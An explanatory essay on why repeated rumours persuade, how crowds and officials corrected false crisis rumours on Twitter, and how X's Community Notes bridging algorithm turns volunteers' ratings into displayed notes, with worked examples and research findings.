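The raters in this experiment were paid and were away from the storm, so anxiety or a wish to help cannot fully explain why repetition persuades people.

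### Ten copies of one source

Repetition should persuade people when the messages come from independent sources. Suppose a reader thinks a report that a bridge has collapsed is as likely to be true as false. A source that is right 60 per cent of the time then confirms it. Such a source is 1.5 times as likely to say "collapsed" if the bridge is down as if it is standing (0.6 divided by 0.4), so the odds become 1.5 to 1. A second source of the same quality who has gone to look separately would raise them to 2.25 to 1, and ten such sources would give

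$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

or 58 to 1, a probability of just over 98 per cent.

If nine of the ten messages are copies of the first, the correct odds are still 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. A reader who mistakes them for ten separate reports becomes nearly certain without any new evidence. If three messages came from real witnesses and seven were copies, the odds should be about 3.4 to 1, or 77 per cent.

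The same mistake can make an unlikely claim seem plausible. If a claim starts with a 1 in 100 chance of being true, one report from the 60 per cent source raises that to about 1.5 per cent. Ten copies mistaken for independent reports would raise it to 37 per cent.

Most people do not do this arithmetic, but experiments suggest that they make a similar error. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports all derived from one primary source as when they came from independent ones. But in a later study, described in RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, people found real agreement more convincing once they understood that the pollsters cited had gathered their evidence separately. They still gave some weight to agreement that traced back to one source. Twitter showed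 readers how many people had retweeted a message but not how many had any separate knowledge of it.

### The case for passing claims on

A rule against repeating anything unconfirmed would have stopped much of the useful work in Haiti, because people with a phone number or a contact could check a plea only after somebody had passed it to them. Repeating a claim can also bring it to the attention of the people it concerns. The federal police were well placed to say whether they were raiding Lakemba, and they did so about an hour after the Sky News tweet. Andrews, Fichet and colleagues found in *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians* that official accounts can help to slow a rumour by posting a denial.

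Official confirmation can also come late. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Chile at 3:34 a.m. on 27 February 2010. *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013) describes how Twitter users soon reported a tsunami at Iloca and Duao, on the coast, and how the authorities at first ignored the reports. According to *Exposing the president*, miscommunication between the national emergency office and the navy's ocean service contributed to the government's failure to issue a tsunami alert right after the earthquake. The waves killed 156 people and left 25 missing. A Twitter user who waited for official confirmation before passing on the reports would have held back a true warning.

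Chile's officials made a mistake, but other official sources may prefer to keep quiet. Spiro and Starbird (2023) argue in *Rumors Have Rules* that rumours can be especially valuable when official sources have a reason to hide information, as an energy company might after causing pollution.

This defence holds even if some early alarms are wrong. Castillo and colleagues report that a large majority of the news spread on Twitter after the Chilean earthquake was true. A false tsunami warning for another part of the country also spread quickly, according to *Yahoo! Clues lets you explore how people search*, a page on Castillo's blog, but most tweets that mentioned it denied or questioned it.

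Whether to pass on an unconfirmed claim also depends on what people will do with it. A tsunami warning that is 60 per cent likely to be true is worth repeating to someone on the beach, who loses little by walking uphill. The same odds are far too low to justify naming a student as a bomber. In either case, the sender can say where the claim came from and that nobody has confirmed it.

### When repetition is evidence

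Repetition is evidence for a claim to the extent that people would have been less likely to repeat it if it were false. Reports from two strangers who each saw the water arrive meet this condition, as do reports from the two eyewitnesses in Verificado19S's rule. Someone who retweets everything with a certain hashtag would have repeated the claim even if it were false, so their retweet is not evidence for it.

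A person who checks first falls somewhere in between. Suppose a volunteer phones the scene before repeating anything, and as a result passes on eight out of ten true claims but only two out of ten false ones. Her repetition then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. If the odds were 1.5 to 1 after the first source's report, they rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. This works only if her call reaches somebody other than the original source, because she learns little if the person who wrote the first tweet repeats his story.

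The number of shares is much weaker evidence. Zubiaga and colleagues found that, among claims that were unresolved when people shared them, those that later proved true received somewhat more retweets. In the Sandy collection, the fakes had more shares. A high count shows that many people thought a post was worth sharing, which may help a relief agency decide what to check first.

Varied wording isn't a reliable sign of independence either. Maddock and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 distinct tweets at random from each category and counted the different words in each sample. Samples of tweets asserting the girl runner story averaged only 260 different words, which is consistent with people copying one another. Samples of tweets asserting the missing student's guilt averaged 486, though that claim was also false. Many people had added their own details and theories, but few could have had independent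 knowledge of who planted the bombs.

Paid raters face the same problem when they look up a fact in a model's answer. Ten web pages may agree because their editors all worked from one news agency report. A rater who counts the pages without tracing their sources can become as overconfident as someone who sees ten retweets of one rumour.

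## How crowds correct false rumours, and how often

If copying can make a false claim more believable, denials might undo some of the harm. During Hurricane Sandy, a blogger described the crowd's "savage correction" of one Twitter user's false reports, although many other people had retweeted them. Researchers use the term "self-correcting crowd" for the idea that enough users will spot and deny a false claim for it to lose support, without anyone being in charge.

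Two early studies of Twitter seem to conflict on how often crowds correct false rumours. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, more of the sampled tweets about false rumours denied them than affirmed them. After the Boston Marathon bombing, one false story had 44 tweets spreading it for every tweet correcting it.

### Denials after the Chilean earthquake

The Chilean findings first appeared in *Twitter under crisis* (2010), and Castillo and colleagues reported the counts again three years later. The researchers collected 4.7 million tweets sent between 27 February and 2 March 2010, either from Santiago's time zone or containing words such as the names of affected towns. They picked out seven true reports and seven false ones by hand, choosing only those that had drawn around 1,000 tweets or more and that a reliable outside source had confirmed or refuted. They then sorted between 42 and 700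 tweets per report by whether the writer affirmed, denied or questioned the claim.

People rarely disputed the true reports, which 1,123 tweets affirmed, 30 questioned and four denied. Of the tweets about the false rumours, 502 affirmed them, 216 questioned them and 836 denied them, so denials made up 54 per cent of these three groups. The proportions varied widely between rumours.

| False rumour | Affirm | Deny | Question |
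|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tsunami warning in Valparaíso | 45 | 605 | 27 |
| Villarrica volcano has become active | 55 | 79 | 76 |
| The vessel *Huáscar* is missing from Talcahuano | 54 | 66 | 63 |
| Large water tower broken in Rancagua | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| Cousin of the footballer Gary Medel is a victim | 44 | 34 | 2 |
| Death of the singer Ricardo Arjona | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Looting in some districts of Santiago | 218 | 2 | 20 |

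The Valparaíso warning accounted for 605 of the 836 denials. The other six rumours had 457 affirmations and 231 denials, and the share of denials among them was 26 per cent. The crowd overwhelmingly corrected the Valparaíso rumour but was divided or mostly wrong about the other six.

Almost nobody denied the false rumour of looting in Santiago. People were looting in Concepción, and one of the seven true reports was about a supermarket there, so the rumour may have seemed plausible. It was also hard to rule out.

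Even so, a denial was good evidence that a claim was false, because people rarely denied true ones. If tweets about true reports outnumbered tweets about false ones by nine to one, then at the rates in the Chilean sample about 95 per cent of all denials would still concern false claims, or 89 per cent without the Valparaíso rumour. A lack of denials was much weaker evidence that a claim was true, as the looting story shows.

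### Three rumours from Boston

Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014), tested the idea on 10.6 million tweets about the marathon bombing. They looked for rumours among the 100 most common hashtags, chose three that had proved false, and sorted the tweets about each into misinformation, corrections and everything else.

The false rumour that a girl had died while running the race grew out of a true report. At about 6:30 p.m. on the day of the attack, NBC News announced that the bombs had killed an eight-year-old spectator. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user assumed that the child was a girl and had been running the race. Within minutes, somebody else had added a photograph of a girl in a different race. That tweet got only 33 retweets in the researchers' collection, but other people soon posted their own versions. In total, there were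 90,668 false tweets and 2,046 corrections, or about 44 to 1.

Corrections peaked in roughly the same hour as the false tweets, and the two often rose and fell together, with the corrections somewhat behind. Some delay is to be expected, because a person who denies a claim must first see it, doubt it and find out more, while repeating it takes one click. The false story also kept circulating at a low level after the corrections had faded, perhaps because the people who had been denying it thought the matter was settled.

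Another rumour held that the bombing was a "false flag", an attack that the US government had staged or carried out itself and blamed on others. Users found photographs of men with heavy backpacks near the finish line and decided they were Navy SEALs or private security contractors. This rumour had 3,793 false tweets and 212 corrections, a ratio of 18 to 1. It picked up again at the end of the collection period, after the police had caught the surviving bomber. Starbird and colleagues read the corrections and concluded that their writers were criticising the speculation in a separate conversation, without engaging the people who believed it.

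The third rumour was the accusation against Sunil Tripathi, the 22-year-old student who had been missing since 16 March. His family was using social media to look for him. A former classmate and others tweeted about the resemblance on the evening of 18 April. Until 2 a.m., people posted only one to three tweets a minute linking him to the attack. The false reports that the police had named him followed at 2:43 and 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3 a.m., the number of false tweets per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690. Some established news organisations also repeated the claim.

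Corrections increased steadily through the night and were starting to overtake the false tweets by the time the FBI named the real suspects, shortly before 6:40 a.m. The announcement ended most of the accusations within a few hours. The discovery of Tripathi's body on 23 April showed that he had died weeks before the bombing.

His case had the lowest ratio of the three, with 22,819 false tweets to 4,485 corrections, or about 5 to 1. But people kept posting corrections long after the accusation had died down, often to discuss what they had learned about the dangers of speculation. These tweets lower the ratio, but they came too late to protect him.

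### What the ratios count

Starbird and colleagues contrasted their Boston ratio of 44 to 1 with a ratio of about 1 to 1 in Chile, but the two ratios measure different things. The Chilean researchers counted only distinct tweets, leaving out identical retweets. Starbird and colleagues classified each distinct tweet, then counted every copy of it under the same label. Their 93,353 tweets containing "girl" and "running" included only 3,275 distinct ones, an average of more than 28 copies of each.

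Suppose ten people each write a false tweet and ten others each write a denial. If each false tweet gets 50 retweets and each denial gets five, the ratio of false tweets to denials is 10 to 10 when retweets are excluded, but 510 to 60, or 8.5 to 1, when they are included.

The Boston paper does not give the number of distinct false tweets and distinct corrections, so nobody can recalculate its ratios by the Chilean method. If none of the corrections of the girl runner story were retweets, all 2,046 would be distinct, leaving at most 1,229 distinct false tweets. That would be 0.6 false tweets per correction, the same as in Chile, but it is unlikely that nobody retweeted a correction. If most of the corrections were instead copies of a few originals, there could have been hundreds of distinct false tweets for each distinct correction. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether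 people wrote fewer denials after the bombing than after the earthquake, or merely copied them less.

The Boston method is more useful for studying what readers saw, because each copy put the claim in front of more people. The Chilean method is better for counting how many people wrote a denial in their own words.

Both studies also use very few rumours, ten false ones in all. Resnick (2014) describes an automatic detector that looked for groups of three similar tweets expressing scepticism, such as "Is this true?", so it would miss any rumour that nobody questioned. In a set of tweets about the Boston bombing, it found 110 distinct rumours and could detect them, on average, ten minutes after the first tweet, so at least a few people had voiced doubts early.

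The way researchers chose their cases may have made crowds look worse at correcting false rumours than they are. A Chilean rumour needed about 1,000 tweets to be included, and researchers found the Boston rumours through popular hashtags. A false claim that users stopped quickly would probably have spread too little for either study to include.

A much larger set of tweets, about politics rather than disasters, gives little support to the optimistic view that crowds correct false rumours. *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election* (Shin, Jian and colleagues, 2016) analysed 330,538 rumour tweets and found that Twitter helped people spread false claims among like-minded followers, and that users seldom corrected them. Partisans may have less reason to give up a convenient rumour than people trying to find out whether a wave is coming.

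### When the police or an airline denies a rumour

Some rumours are about an organisation that knows whether they are true. Andrews and colleagues examined two of these, the supposed police raids in Lakemba during the Sydney siege and the supposed hijacking of a plane from the Canadian airline WestJet. Like the Boston researchers, they counted every copy, but they found far more correction. For the Lakemba raids, 493 tweets affirmed the rumour and 736 denied it. For the hijacking, 7,875 affirmed it and 7,176 denied it, although the collection missed most of the first half hour.

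These two rumours are not typical. The researchers picked them from a set of 15 partly because an official account had started or boosted a strong correction.

In Lakemba, users had largely stopped repeating the rumour before the police denied it. At 12:19 p.m. a reporter tweeted that police and community sources had told him there were no raids, and affirmations began to decline a couple of minutes later. By 12:30 users were posting fewer than four affirmations and fewer than four denials a minute. The Australian Federal Police posted their denial at 12:50, and a minute later denials reached 62 a minute, almost all of them retweets of the police. More than half of all denials were copies of this message, so most came after the rumour had largely subsided. Affirmations never again rose above two a minute. Andrews and colleagues think the police may have prevented a revival, but they point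 out that a record of tweets cannot establish cause.

On 10 January 2015, a flight-tracking website showed a WestJet plane from Vancouver to Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, as sending 7500, the code for a hijacking. The most likely cause was an error in the website's ground equipment. Half an hour after the first tweet, people were posting roughly 400 messages a minute affirming the hijacking. WestJet denied it while the rumour was still near its height.

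Nobody on WestJet's social media team was on duty, but one member noticed the hijacking rumour at home. The company had a plan for a hijacking but not for a false report of one. The plane was in its final descent, so the staff could not contact it directly. They were almost sure the story was false, and decided to deny it rather than wait about five minutes for confirmation. The airline posted two denials at 4:53 p.m., and by 4:55 users were posting more than 500 denials a minute, most of them retweets of the airline. Posts affirming the rumour fell and did not recover, though they may have begun to fall slightly earlier. Of the 13 crisis rumours the researchers had studied, this one had the fastest and most effective correction. WestJet's executives later approved 100 tweets in advance for various emergencies.

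Accounts that had spread the rumours received fewer retweets for their corrections than for their original claims. PzFeed, a "breaking news" account, received 1,906 retweets for affirming the hijacking and 385 for denying it. A Sydney television station, 9 News, received 62 for reporting the Lakemba raids and 32 for denying them. Some users may have preferred to retweet the police or the airline once those organisations had made statements.

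### Who corrects, and whom

A person can correct their own earlier message, someone else's, or a claim in general without addressing anyone. Arif, Robinson and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Correcting Crowd*, studied how people choose among these options. They examined tweets from two crises and interviewed 15 people who had posted some of them. The interviewees differed over who was responsible for checking and correcting information. They also had different audiences in mind, which influenced how they made corrections.

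In a talk about this research, *Unpacking the Self-Correcting Crowd*, Starbird (2016) added that people's decisions depend on what they think their audience does with the information. Someone who believes that hardly anyone saw a mistake might quietly delete it, while someone whose followers have passed it on has a reason to post a correction. The interviews help us understand such reasoning, but we can't tell from them how common each kind of correction is, and people who noticed a false rumour but stayed silent may have reasoned differently.

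Deleting a false tweet stops new readers from finding it but doesn't tell people who have already seen it that it was false. A Sky News broadcaster deleted a tweet about the Lakemba raids after it had been retweeted 54 times. Of the three local news channels whose reports spread most widely, only 9 News posted a correction.

Many people say they correct others. In *Who reports witnessing and performing corrections on social media*, Tang, Vraga and colleagues (2024) surveyed adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and France. Younger people, more educated people and those who often came across misinformation were more likely to report seeing and making corrections. These are self-reports, and it is easier to remember correcting a stranger than scrolling past a false post. *Online Silence* cites several studies in which people hesitated to challenge false posts, even though other research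 shows that corrections influence onlookers, especially when they include a credible source.

Corrections from friends work better than corrections from strangers, according to research cited in *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025). In another experiment cited there, people on Twitter retweeted lower-quality material after automated accounts that looked human corrected them. These findings are discouraging for correcting rumours in a crisis, when someone following a hashtag mostly reads posts by strangers.

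Corrections reach some readers. In the survey behind the American Press Institute's *How false information spreads and gets corrected on Twitter*, 64 per cent of people who used Twitter for news said they had seen something there that they later discovered was untrue. Of these, 59 per cent mentioned another tweet when asked how they had found out. Only 16 per cent said they had posted or retweeted a claim they later found to be false. The survey could not capture cases in which people never learned that a claim was false, because they would not have known to report them.

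### Mistaken corrections

A denial can also be wrong. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one is, using experiments in Germany, Italy and Britain. Participants judged the accuracy of news items on subjects such as COVID, climate change and 5G, while the researchers varied the accompanying user comments. The experiments produced more than 170,000 observations.

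Comments that correctly disputed false news made people less inclined to believe it. Miscorrections, the researchers' term for comments that wrongly dispute true news, could also reduce belief in that news.

The evidence suggested that people reading the comments gave extra weight to the information they saw last, a recency effect, rather than weighing the arguments systematically. If so, a correct comment may help partly because of where it appears, and a mistaken comment in the same place can benefit equally.

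These experiments used ordinary news, so the size and direction of their effects may not carry over to a fast-moving emergency. Miscorrections can apparently be rare in a crisis, since only four of the 840 denials in the Chilean data concerned true reports. None of the 144 classified tweets about the real tsunami at Iloca and Duao denied it. But the researchers chose seven true reports that reliable sources had confirmed. A true report that was never confirmed because other users shouted it down would not appear in the sample.

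Anyone who wants to encourage corrections therefore has to consider how well the correctors can tell true rumours from false ones. More comments will help if the correctors are usually right, but if they are guessing, they may make readers doubt everything, which is dangerous when a real evacuation warning is among the messages.

### How Starbird changed her mind

Starbird had begun her career among the volunteers of Haiti, and expected her research on rumours to be encouraging as well. According to *The Rumor Clinic* (2024), the Pulitzer Center's profile of her, her early data seemed to show users quickly correcting false claims before they did much damage. If crowds reliably challenged false rumours, she and her colleagues hoped to build a tool that would detect the challenges and flag the rumours automatically.

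Her first few studies changed her mind. In the Boston paper, she and her co-authors already wrote that the idea of a self-correcting crowd "may be overly optimistic". By the time of the profile, she had concluded that corrections of crisis rumours were rare, usually came too late, and reached far fewer people than the original claims. The WestJet case was an exception, but the correction took an airline with direct access to air traffic control.

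In 2019 Starbird co-founded the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, where students and researchers work in shifts to find rumours and publish explanations of them. They mainly aim to help election officials, judges and others who must act on disputed claims. Starbird acknowledges that the effect of this work is hard to measure.

Starbird has also been the subject of a rumour, which claimed that an election project she had worked on had colluded with government agencies to censor millions of tweets. According to the profile, the project had flagged nearly 5,000 posts to social media companies, which removed about a tenth of them. Other researchers advised Starbird to lie low, and she waited months before responding. She now thinks she should have responded sooner. The journalist Maria Ressa later told her that there is a "golden hour" for correcting a rumour, and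 that she had missed it.

### What a correction requires

A crowd can correct a false rumour only if someone can check it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which reviews earlier research on crises, notes that unverified information spreads when the crowd cannot check a claim or the authorities issue no correction. WestJet could confirm within minutes that its plane was safe, but no Twitter user could prove that the government had not planned the Boston bombing. People who believed it had could treat an official denial as part of the plot.

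Correcting a checkable claim also requires someone who can check it and is willing to say what they found. The reporter who first denied the Lakemba raids had sources to ask, but most people who read about the raids did not. They could help by passing on a denial, but only after someone else had checked the claim.

The correction must then reach the people who saw the error. Resnick's team estimated who might have seen each message by comparing the follower lists of the accounts that had posted it. In several cases, corrections reached many people, but almost none of them had received the rumour. Counting corrections cannot reveal this problem, because even one correction for every false tweet would do little good if the two groups of readers hardly overlapped.

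A source's older messages can undermine its own corrections. Jong's *Self-correcting mechanisms and echo-effects in social media* examined 58,931 tweets from the six hours after an armed man entered a television studio, three weeks after the attack on *Charlie Hebdo*. Users helped dispel rumours, two of which began as misunderstood jokes, but they also kept sharing a source's older tweets after the source had posted newer facts.

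X users can also check a claim by asking Grok, the platform's own chatbot, which answers in the same thread, where other readers may see it. This could help when a post reuses an old photograph or repeats a story that journalists have already investigated. In the first minutes of a crisis, however, a chatbot that searches the web may find little except the same unconfirmed posts, and it has no witness at the scene. It could then mistake ten copies of one report for ten separate reports, as a person might. Users who all ask the same chatbot are also relying on a single check, so one wrong answer could become a miscorrection that thousands of people repeat.

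Even a short correction on Twitter can tell people what is wrong with a rumour and show them the evidence, but a preference label usually records neither. A Twitter user who posted a link to a hospital's own statement could change the minds of people who had already believed a rumour, however many others were still repeating it. A rater who discovers that answer A gives a dangerous dose of a medicine can choose answer B, but if three other raters miss the mistake and prefer A, a majority vote will discard her judgement. The other raters won't learn what she found, so they may make the same mistake with the next answer.

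## How Community Notes turns volunteers' ratings into a verdict

The Twitter users who argued over rumours from Boston and Sydney did not have to reach a joint decision. Each reader saw some of the claims and denials and made up their own mind. On Community Notes, volunteers still choose which posts to check, but a fixed rule combines their ratings of each note to determine whether everyone else on X sees it. Community Notes therefore falls between an open crisis crowd and the organised rating that AI developers pay for.

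### From a proposed note to a public one

According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), anyone who wants to join needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number, and a record of following the platform's rules. New members can only rate notes at first. Once their ratings have matched the eventual verdicts often enough, they can also write notes, usually a sentence or two on why a post may be misleading, with links to sources. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

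Every note starts as "needs more ratings", when only contributors can see it. If it scores highly enough, X changes its status to "currently rated helpful" and displays it under the post. A very low score makes it "currently rated not helpful". X keeps updating the scores as ratings arrive, so a displayed note can disappear, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains.

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it displayed a note if at least 84 per cent of raters found it helpful. Twitter employees Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues wanted a better method than counting votes. In *Birdwatch* (2022), they point out that a large group may approve of a misleading note because it fits what they already believe, and that a well-sourced note can put people off by sounding argumentative. On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced the 84 per cent rule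 with the bridging algorithm.

### The formula

The algorithm counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note:

$$r = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- $r$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$.
- $\mu$ is a starting value for all ratings, which reflects how readily raters in general choose "helpful".
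- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. It is above zero for someone who finds most notes helpful.
- $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.
- $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a line with zero in the middle.
- $f_n$ is the note's position on the same line.

The term $f_u \cdot f_n$ is positive and raises the prediction if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and is negative and lowers the prediction if they are on opposite sides. The program calculates these positions from the ratings alone, without being given anyone's politics, and places people who rate the same notes alike near one another.

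To find all these values, the program looks for the ones that make its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. It also adds a penalty for values far from zero, a technique called regularisation, which prevents it from reading too much into a handful of ratings. The quantity it minimises is

$$\sum (r_{\text{actual}} - r)^2 + \lambda_i I + \lambda_f F$$

Here $I$ is the sum of the squares of the intercepts $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$, and $F$ is the sum of the squares of the viewpoint positions $f_u$ and $f_n$. In *Birdwatch*, Twitter's researchers set the penalty on intercepts, $\lambda_i$, at 0.15 and the penalty on viewpoints, $\lambda_f$, at 0.03. The algorithm rewards agreement between the two sides by penalising intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoints.

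### Why support from one side counts for less

Suppose 30 people, all at position 1 on the line, rate a note as helpful, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.3 for each of them, which leaves 0.7 to explain. The note might be very helpful ($i_n$ = 0.7), it might simply appeal to this side ($f_n$ = 0.7), or both might be partly true. We can't tell which from these ratings, because each explanation fits them equally well.

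The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on the same amount of $f_n$, so the model fits the ratings with the mixture that has the smallest total penalty, which is one part helpfulness to five parts viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on $i_n$ currently has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness. With a penalty of that strength, and one-fifth as much on $f_n$, the note gets an $i_n$ of 0.11 and an $f_n$ of 0.56. It needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 to appear in public, so it stays hidden. If the two penalties were swapped, its $i_n$ would be 0.56, and it could pass the threshold without any ratings from the other side.

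Now suppose people at position −1 also find the note helpful. Raising $f_n$ would worsen the predictions for them, so viewpoint can no longer explain the approval. Only raising $i_n$ improves the predictions for both groups, so the note's score rises.

### A popular note that stays hidden

The two notes below have different numbers of raters, and note B's raters are split evenly between two groups that would not normally agree. All raters are at 1 or −1, and $\mu + i_u$ is again 0.3 for everyone.

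| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---:|---:|
| **"Helpful" ratings from people at 1** | 80 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| **"Helpful" ratings from people at −1** | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| **All "helpful" ratings** | 85 of 100 | 32 of 40 |
| **Note's position, $f_n$** | 0.39 | 0 |
| **Note's score, $i_n$** | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| **Verdict under the 84 per cent rule** | Displayed | Not displayed |
| **Verdict at the 0.40 threshold** | Not displayed | Displayed |

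Note A has more "helpful" ratings than Note B, by a factor of more than two, and a higher share of its ratings are "helpful", but it scores lower. Without the penalties, the formula would give the two sides equal weight regardless of how many people were on each. Note A's approval rates of 100 and 25 per cent average 62.5 per cent, and subtracting the 0.3 leaves 0.325. Note B's rates average 80 per cent, which leaves 0.50. The penalties reduce these scores to 0.29 and 0.41.

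The example fixes the raters' positions in advance, but the real program estimates them along with everything else. Placing the raters nearer the middle, at 0.5 and −0.5, would not change either verdict.

### The current rules

The 0.40 threshold dates from 2022 and still applies, but X has since added other rules. A note must now also have an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and sufficiently more "helpful" than "not helpful" ratings. X waits briefly before displaying an approved note, and locks its status two weeks after it was written.

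X also filters the raters. In the 2022 version, the program scored the notes once, dropped anyone whose early ratings had matched fewer than 66 per cent of its provisional verdicts, then scored the notes again. This removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. The filter removes careless raters, but it may also remove people who are often right when most others are wrong.

X now runs other models alongside the original one, including some for particular topics or groups of contributors and a "Gaussian" scorer introduced in November 2025. When Laprevotte rebuilt the original model, only 59 per cent of the notes X had displayed met both its $i_n$ and its $f_n$ conditions. Part of the gap arises because his reconstruction matched X's model only moderately well. But $i_n$ ≥ 0.40 is best understood as the main rule, and some notes reach the public by other routes. X publishes the code and the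 data, so outsiders can check most of this.

### Who supplies the ratings

In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20 per cent of the raters supplied 80 per cent of the ratings. Very active raters also tended to return to notes about the same people's posts. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of different authors whose posts a rater covered, and it levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when they shuffled the authors at random.

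Researchers estimated raters' political leanings from the tenth of the ratings that concerned posts by accounts already identified as Democratic or Republican. Rating a correction of a Republican's post as helpful counted as a sign of leaning Democratic, and rejecting it counted as a sign of leaning Republican. The most active tenth of raters were more clearly split into two camps than the rest, and leaned more Republican. However, this measure treats every rating as political, so someone who approved corrections because they were accurate would look partisan if most of the corrections they saw concerned one party.

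Nudo and colleagues then ran X's scoring code again without the busiest raters. When they removed ten people, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3 per cent) lost their "helpful" status, and 7,768 notes rated not helpful changed status. They then removed 10,000 people, less than 1 per cent of all raters. Of the notes rated not helpful either before or after this removal, only 69 per cent had that status both times.

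These people were powerful partly because they rated so much, so removing them also removes an enormous number of ratings. A note just above the threshold can fall below it because it has fewer ratings. Nudo and colleagues did not compare this with removing the same number of ratings at random, so their simulations can't separate the effect of the busy raters' opinions from the effect of how much they rated. The researchers also let the program rescore old notes that X would have locked. Even so, a verdict meant to represent broad agreement can depend on whether a few very busy people took part.

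The rule may influence how people rate. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the 2022 switch, which Twitter had announced to contributors in a banner. After the switch, negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent of all interactions between contributors, but they followed the division into two camps less closely. The pattern was similar among contributors active in both periods. Other changes to the platform could explain some of the shift. If the banner made a difference, developers should consider what they tell paid raters about how their labels will be combined.

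### Ratings from randomly chosen users

Most contributors come across notes while using X normally, so people who follow an account are more likely to rate notes on its posts. The viewpoint term corrects for this only if the followers' shared opinion lies along the line the algorithm has found. For example, if a singer's fans are split evenly between left and right and all approve a note defending him, the algorithm could count their enthusiasm for him as agreement between political opponents.

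As a partial remedy, X occasionally shows notes to users picked at random, and labels their ratings "population sampled" in the public data. Laprevotte uses these ratings as a fairer test of quality, because the raters did not come to the note through their own feeds. X also uses them as a filter, so poor ratings from randomly notified users can hold back a note even if the people who found it themselves favoured it. In the singer's case, most people in a random sample would not be fans.

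Among the notes that X displayed between November 2025 and August 2026, about 91 per cent of the "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings from randomly chosen users were "helpful". This is good evidence that displayed notes also appeal to people who do not seek them out. But users can ignore the request to rate a note, so those who respond are still partly self-selected. They also judge whether a note is helpful, and may be no better able to check its facts than anyone else.

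### How accurate the notes are

Wojcik and colleagues tested the new algorithm in April 2022 by surveying 15,935 Twitter users. Some saw potentially misleading tweets alone, and others saw the same tweets with notes. People who saw notes that the algorithm had selected were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. However, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

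The survey measured whether notes changed people's minds, but a false note could do that too if it were persuasive. More direct evidence of accuracy comes from a study cited by Laprevotte, in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. However, the study covered only one subject, on which good sources were easy to find.

It is less clear that bridging chooses better notes than the 84 per cent rule did. Bertani and colleagues asked ten outside evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after it. The later notes had a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5, but with so few notes the difference could easily have been due to chance. Because it requires wider agreement, the new rule also gave a verdict on fewer notes.

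### Too late for most of the sharing

Displayed notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, according to figures cited by Bertani and colleagues, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. The false accusation against Sunil Tripathi spread mostly in a single night, so a note arriving the next day would have come too late to help him.

Part of the delay comes from the formula. Because of the nine or so extra ratings that the penalty effectively adds, a note with few real ones needs a much stronger response. Take what remains of each rating after subtracting $\mu$, $i_u$ and $f_u \cdot f_n$. In a note with $k$ ratings, the average of these remainders must be at least

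$$0.40 \times \left(1 + \frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

The required average is 0.47 with 50 ratings and 0.76 with 10. If $\mu + i_u$ is 0.3 and the raters are evenly balanced, ten unanimous "helpful" ratings average only 0.70 after subtracting the 0.3, so the note needs more ratings.

Many notes never receive the extra ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undisplayed notes that met every condition of the original model except the score. A third would eventually have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Among those old enough to follow for at least six months, 69 per cent received no ratings from established contributors after their third day.

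The shortage is worse in small languages. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X displayed 10.9 per cent of all scored notes but only 7.8 per cent of those in Greek. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, about half the overall median of 37. The difference in display rates disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings. After an earthquake in Greece, a sound note might therefore stay hidden because too few people were available to rate it.

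Several studies cited by Laprevotte found that notes reduced reposts of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. Other research he cites found that notes typically appeared after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement had happened. If a note halves the sharing that remains, it prevents only about a tenth of the total. This would help explain why another study he cites found that introducing Community Notes had a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation.

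### Biased and coordinated raters

Nobody knows for certain which notes on X deserve to be displayed, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated raters and notes with known qualities and ran X's open-source code on them. When 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm displayed all but 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. With 20,000 notes and ratings spread as unevenly as on X, it failed to display roughly 40 per cent or more of the helpful notes, even though every rater was honest.

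The errors depended on the raters' habits. If raters differed greatly in leniency, more than 80 per cent of helpful notes stayed hidden. If the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those displayed did not meet the required standard. Results were better when raters tended to judge notes from the other side.

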